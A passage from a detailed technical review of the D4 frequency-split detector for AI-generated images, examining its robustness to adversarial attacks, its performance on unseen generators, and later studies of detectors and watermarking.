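The worry about hidden gradients applies to D3 because its accuracy against short attacks is so high. It also applies in another form to the first version of the paper, where the best result, about 70% against a 500-step attack, came from a randomised ensemble. Athalye and colleagues list randomness as one way a defence can hide its gradients, and an attacker can often overcome it by averaging over many random draws. The published D4 uses four fixed networks. It also relies on adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues examined and did not consider a case of hidden gradients.

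Hooda and colleagues replied by arguing that D3 shows none of the five signs. Some of their results support this. Larger budgets help the attacker, as the StarGAN figures show. More steps also help, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this among its further checks.

The comparison between query attacks and white-box attacks is less reassuring. With changes of up to 16/255, the 50-step gradient attacks left D3's accuracy at 100%, while Square left it at 96.6%. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that a query attacker can, so the gradient attacks must have missed some changes that exist. (The paper also gives 100% for the full suite at this budget. That can't be right, because the suite includes Square.)

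The 1,000-step attack partly answers the objection. It fooled D3 on 39% of images, far more than Square did, so the gradients do help an attacker who takes enough steps, and 50 seems to have been too few. But accuracy fell by 8 points between 50 and 500 steps and by another 31 between 500 and 1,000, so the attack was still improving when it ended. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they stopped improving, which took up to 10,000 steps. D3's accuracy against a white-box attacker who takes more steps is therefore probably below the 61% measured here, possibly far below.

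Later research suggests that white-box defence, which Hooda and colleagues left to future work, remains hard. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked four detectors of AI-generated images, and the stronger white-box attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy to about 0%. Adversarial training often made the detectors worse, in many cases leaving them near 50% accuracy even on unaltered images, which is no better than guessing. The same kind of training did not collapse on the simple task of telling dogs from cats.

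D4's networks also depend on adversarial training, but they did not collapse in this way. Even the full-spectrum ResNet50 kept an AP of 98%. It isn't clear why. Giving the network frequencies instead of pixels might help, or Hooda and colleagues may have trained against smaller changes. They don't report how large a change they allowed in training.

### Attacks prepared on a stand-in

Many real forgers may fit neither description. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) consider white-box attacks largely unrealistic because attackers rarely have access to a deployed detector's weights. They also consider extensive querying often infeasible, and think a forger is more likely to prepare the image on a stand-in detector and submit it once, as Carlini and Farid did.

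The test used five detectors of manipulated faces. A gradient attack prepared on one detector fooled the others 90% of the time when the images came from the dataset the detectors had trained on, and 67% when they came from a second dataset. The best variant of adversarial training, which trained each detector on attacks prepared on several different detectors, cut the average success rate of three attacks from 69% to 14% on the first dataset, but only from 56% to 54% on the second.

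In one test, Hooda and colleagues altered images to fool a full-spectrum detector, which served as a stand-in for D3, and then gave those images to D3. D3 classified all of them correctly for $\ell_2$ budgets up to 10, but only 1.4% at a budget of 20. When they instead limited the largest change to any one value, accuracy stayed at 100% up to 16/255 and fell to 49.1% at 32/255. The successful changes were large, averaging about 23 levels per value at the $\ell_2$ budget of 20, and would probably be visible as noise.

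D3 resists images prepared on a substitute detector that uses the full frequency spectrum very well. A forger who had read the paper would more likely build a similar ensemble, with four networks and its own split of the frequencies, and prepare the images on that. No version of the paper tests this attack.

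## Images from other generators, and use against misuse

In practice, a detector has to handle subjects and generators that were not in its training data. Hooda and colleagues tested D4 on new subjects, then on new generators.

### From bedrooms to faces

The first test used three versions of D4, each trained on bedroom images from one diffusion model. Each version had to distinguish faces made by the same model from real celebrity portraits in the CelebaHQ dataset. The attacker used SurFree, the most successful attack on D4 in the main bedroom test.

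| Generator | D4: AP | D4: ASR | Full-spectrum: AP | Full-spectrum: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 93% | 28% | 98% | 95% |
| DDIM | 78% | 15% | 98% | 97% |
| PNDM | 97% | 0% | 97% | 100% |

D4 scored exactly the same on LDM faces as on LDM bedrooms. It ranked DDIM faces much less accurately, but Hooda and colleagues argue that an attack success rate of 15% instead of 97% probably makes up for this.

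Jha and co-authors suggest that a full-spectrum detector can overfit to a few fragile features peculiar to bedrooms, while splitting the spectrum forces each of D4's networks to learn more robust traces of the generator. The table shows little sign of such overfitting. The full-spectrum detector ranked faces at least as well as D4 did. SurFree already fooled it often on bedrooms, the kind of image it had trained on, and fooled it about as often on faces. D4's advantage carries over to a new subject, but these results don't show that overfitting is the reason.

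### Generators missing from the training data

For the second test, Hooda and colleagues ran the version of D4 trained on LDM bedrooms on images from other generators. They compared it with CNNDet, the detector that Carlini and Farid had attacked, which was trained only on ProGAN images. They also combined the two detectors, counting an image as fake if either one labeled it fake. They repeated the test on faces and reported the results in the paper's supplement. Each cell below gives AP on unaltered images, then ASR in brackets.

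| Images | CNNDet | D4 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms, LDM | 62% (blank) | 93% (28%) | 93% (28%) |
| Bedrooms, DDIM | 68% (100%) | 70% (9%) | 70% (9%) |
| Bedrooms, PNDM | 64% (100%) | 79% (19%) | 79% (19%) |
| Bedrooms, StyleGAN | 95% (100%) | 67% (14%) | 80% (54%) |
| Bedrooms, ProGAN | 100% (100%) | 59% (28%) | 100% (63%) |
| Bedrooms, Diff-StyleGAN2 | 100% (100%) | 67% (11%) | 94% (67%) |
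| Faces, LDM | 66% (100%) | 93% (28%) | 93% (29%) |
| Faces, DDIM | 64% (100%) | 79% (4%) | 79% (4%) |
| Faces, PNDM | 67% (100%) | 93% (33%) | 93% (33%) |
| Faces, ProGAN | 97% (100%) | 73% (68%) | 83% (64%) |

A detector that ranks equal numbers of real and fake images at random has an AP of about 50%, so D4's 59% on ProGAN bedrooms is not far above guessing. D4 does better on other diffusion models, although its AP on bedrooms falls from 93% to 70% and 79%. CNNDet, by contrast, scores high on GANs and low on diffusion models.

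D4 did better on PNDM faces (93%) than on PNDM bedrooms (79%), although it had apparently trained only on bedrooms, so familiarity does not explain all of these results. The difference might arise because AP also depends on the real photographs in the test, which come from different datasets for bedrooms and faces.

Hooda and colleagues conclude that D4 complements existing detectors. The AP figures support this for GAN images, where combining D4 with CNNDet always beats D4 alone. On diffusion images, the combination scores almost the same as D4 alone, so CNNDet adds very little.

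### Why adding a detector seems to help the attacker

The attack success rates (ASRs) for GAN-generated bedroom images look impossible at first. On StyleGAN images, attacks succeed 14% of the time against D4 and 54% of the time against the combination, which labels an image fake if either detector does. Any image that gets past the combination also gets past D4, so the combination's ASR should be no higher than D4's. The ProGAN and Diff-StyleGAN2 results have the same discrepancy.

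A likely explanation, which the paper does not state, is that ASR counts only the images a detector caught before the attack. Suppose D4 catches a share $a$ of the unaltered StyleGAN images and misses the rest. The missed images don't count towards D4's own ASR. They do count towards the combination's ASR, because CNNDet catches them, and the attacker then only has to fool CNNDet, which is easy. If CNNDet catches every StyleGAN image and always falls to the attack, and the attack succeeds on 14% of the images that D4 catches, then

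$$(1-a) + 0.14\,a = 0.54$$

which gives $a \approx 0.53$. D4 would have missed almost half of the StyleGAN images with no attack at all. After the attack, 54% of all the StyleGAN images would get past D4, not 14%. The same calculation gives 63% for ProGAN and 67% for Diff-StyleGAN2.

The blank cell for CNNDet on LDM bedrooms fits this reading. If CNNDet detected none of those images before the attack, there was nothing to attack, so there was no rate to report.

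A low ASR is therefore weak evidence of safety when AP is also low. This weakens the argument that D4's low ASR on DDIM faces makes up for its lower AP, since some of those faces may have evaded D4 without being altered. The main bedroom result could also be somewhat worse than the ASR suggests. If D4 missed 10% of LDM images before the attack and SurFree fooled it on 28% of the rest, about 35% of all the images would get through. The paper doesn't give the share of fakes D4 misses at its cut-off, or its false-alarm rate, for any of these tests.

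### Compression, blur and noise

Images on social media have usually been compressed or resized. Hooda and colleagues applied three common kinds of processing to LDM bedroom images and measured AP again, without an attacker. AP stayed at 93% after blurring but fell to 83% after JPEG compression at quality 80 and to 78% after adding random noise. Frank and colleagues had also found noise to be the main weakness of frequency-based detection.

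The blur result may overstate how well D4 works. The paper describes the processing as applied to the deepfakes. If the real photographs stayed sharp, the blur itself could have helped D4 tell the two apart.

A fourth test used an attack designed for frequency-based detectors. The attacker computes the difference between the average spectrum of many fakes and that of many real photographs, treats it as the generator's fingerprint, and subtracts an intensified version from each fake. This removes the peaks that form the grid pattern. D4's AP was still 92%, even though LDM has the clearest grid of the diffusion models that Ricker and colleagues examined. Hooda and colleagues attribute this to D4's use of many frequencies besides the peaks.

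The D4 paper does not test images that were altered to fool D4 and then compressed or resized. That order matters for a forger who posts on social media, because the processing could destroy the alteration.

### Later studies of detectors under attack

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, did test that order. They work at the CISPA research centre and Ruhr University Bochum, and presented the study at DIMVA, a security conference, in July 2026. They attacked four detectors, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. In their strongest attack, they altered an image to fool three of the detectors at once, resizing it at random during the process so that the change would survive resizing, and then tried it on the fourth.

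On Stable Diffusion images, this attack cut the average AUC from 98% to 4%. An AUC this far below 50% means the detectors scored nearly all the altered fakes as more genuine than the altered real photographs. After the researchers shrank the images to 75% of their size and compressed them at JPEG quality 50, the AUC was still only 11%. A query attack did far less damage, leaving the AUC at 80%, but it was limited to 500 queries per image.

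D4's published tests cover the opposite case, in which the attacker makes many queries and uses no stand-in detectors. Mavali and colleagues neither test nor cite D4, so its performance against their strongest attack is unknown.

They also attacked HIVE, a commercial detector, with images prepared on all four open detectors. HIVE's accuracy fell from 96% to 84% on fakes, but from 99% to 52% on real photographs, which the attack had altered to look fake. Hooda and colleagues tested only attacks that make a fake look real. Making a real photograph look fake is also misuse, since it lets someone discredit genuine evidence. D4 could be especially exposed to this because, under at-least-one voting, an attacker would have to fool only one of the four networks.

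The *RAID* benchmark provides 72,000 altered images for testing new detectors, 24,000 at each of three budgets, all prepared against seven detectors together. In a small trial with 50 generated images, the alterations also lowered the accuracy of two commercial detectors, Sightengine's from 66% to 0% and HIVE's from 60% to 44%. The RAID paper neither tests nor cites D4. D4's code is public, so anyone could run it on these images, but for a fair result D4 would first need training on the benchmark's four generators.

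### Newer defences

Like D4, some later defences perform slightly worse on ordinary images in exchange for robustness. Mavali and colleagues rebuilt one of their detectors on a version of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, that had already been fine-tuned to resist small changes. This raised the AUC under the strongest attack from about 0% to between 69% and 76%, but lowered it on unaltered images from 91% to between 84% and 88%.

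Shahjahan and colleagues studied a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adjusts the generator itself until its images fool a stand-in detector. Nothing is added to the images afterwards, so there is no perturbation budget. Of seven recent detectors, six scored between 49% and 66% on such images. The best, a 2025 detector by Yang and colleagues, scored 82%, and adding DCT statistics, image noise patterns and shuffled patches to it raised its score to 97%. They did not test D4, whose mathematical argument covers only small changes to a fixed image and so doesn't apply to this attack.

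*HARD-Xception* (Vagadiya, Sen and Hasan, 2026) describes the detector most similar to D4, a deepfake detector for faces. Like D4, it divides the DCT of an image into non-overlapping bands, gives each band to its own network and uses adversarial training. Its abstract does not mention D4. The abstract reports improved results on altered images and on a new dataset, but calls the experiments preliminary.

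D4 and HARD-Xception differ in ways that could affect robustness. D4 divides frequencies so that its networks are as alike as possible, whereas HARD-Xception gives each network a single band, so its low-frequency and high-frequency networks are likely to differ in strength. HARD-Xception also merges its networks' outputs instead of letting them vote, so an attacker may be able to push the merged result across the decision threshold through the weakest band. HARD-Xception's good results therefore offer some support for dividing the spectrum, but not for D4's way of doing it.

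There appears to be no published independent test of D4.

### Whether current generators still leave traces

Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that D4 may fail on future generators whose images lack redundant traces across frequencies. Mavali and colleagues think generators are moving in this direction. A fake-image detector relies on a generator's small errors, which should shrink as generators get better at imitating real photographs, whereas an object classifier relies on lasting differences, such as those between cats and dogs.

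Existing detectors do badly on newer generators. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 published methods without retraining them, on 2.6 million images that included output from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75% accuracy. On images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, average accuracy was only 18% to 30%, so the detectors labelled most of these fakes as real. CNNDet, also called CNNSpot, came last overall with 37.5%. The study did not test D4. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that compares 15 image detectors, many of the detectors scored close to chance on Chameleon, a set of fakes that people had mistaken for real photographs.

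A detector can fail because it never learned a generator's traces, even if the traces are there. In the *RAID* experiments, CNNDet had an AUC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing, on images from three versions of Stable Diffusion and from DeepFloyd IF. After retraining on images from the same four generators, it reached 99%. Ren and colleagues also found that three detectors with the same architecture averaged 66%, 63% and 57%, depending on which generators had supplied their training images.

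Those four generators are no longer new. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (November 2026) covers more recent ones, none of which supplied training images in that study. The best score among its 12 detector set-ups was 99.7 out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 76.4 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. SPAI, a detector that looks for departures from the normal spectrum of real photographs, scored 62.9 on GPT-Image-2 as published and 71.9 after retraining on images from other generators. So detectors still pick up something in GPT-Image-2 images, but much less reliably than in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images.

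Images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. Mavali and colleagues tested four detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, which averaged an AUC of 94% on images that GPT-4o made in April 2025. That figure may be too high, because the real photographs came from a separate collection of uncompressed images. The detectors could have relied on differences between the two collections that had nothing to do with AI.

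None of these results settles whether D4 would work on images from other generators. It needs the images to contain traces that are spread widely enough to be detected from a quarter of the frequencies. Repeating Hooda and colleagues' experiment with random subsets of the frequencies on images from a current generator would test this directly.

### Availability, and detection beside watermarking

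The University of Michigan offers the D4 software through its open-source support programme. The listing credits Hooda and colleagues as the inventors and links to the code. It suggests uses in digital forensics, social media, law enforcement and journalism, but names no organisation that uses D4. It describes the method as theoretically validated and doesn't mention the problems with the lemmas.

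Hooda and colleagues point out that wider use of D4 could expose people who alter generated images for harmless reasons, such as staying anonymous on a social network. They believe the benefits outweigh this risk.

Jha has also co-written two broader papers on the misuse of generative AI. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), Barrett, Boyd and 21 co-authors report on a workshop at Google that Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison helped organise. The paper warns that attackers can use generative AI to invent new attacks and to make existing ones faster and more effective.

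The second paper, *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), is more directly relevant to D4. It surveys watermarking, in which a generator hides a signal in each image as it makes it. Jha is one of its 14 authors, as are Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, whose work on attacks D4 builds on. According to *SoK*, detectors that look for accidental traces in finished images, as D4 does, often perform poorly, lose accuracy as generators improve, and cannot offer a theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Reported error rates rarely fall below one in a thousand, and they come from limited datasets. Even at that rate, a platform that checked a million real photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand.

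Zhao and colleagues consider watermarking potentially more reliable because it does not depend on a generator's mistakes, but they call it "not a silver bullet". Mavali and colleagues explain that detectors like D4 might still be needed because watermarking works only if generator companies cooperate. A forger can also use a custom generator with no watermark or try to remove the mark. These are the cases in which a forger is also most likely to alter an image to fool a detector.

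Both papers Jha co-wrote give the joint position of a large group, and neither states Jha's own view of how much detectors like D4 can contribute.
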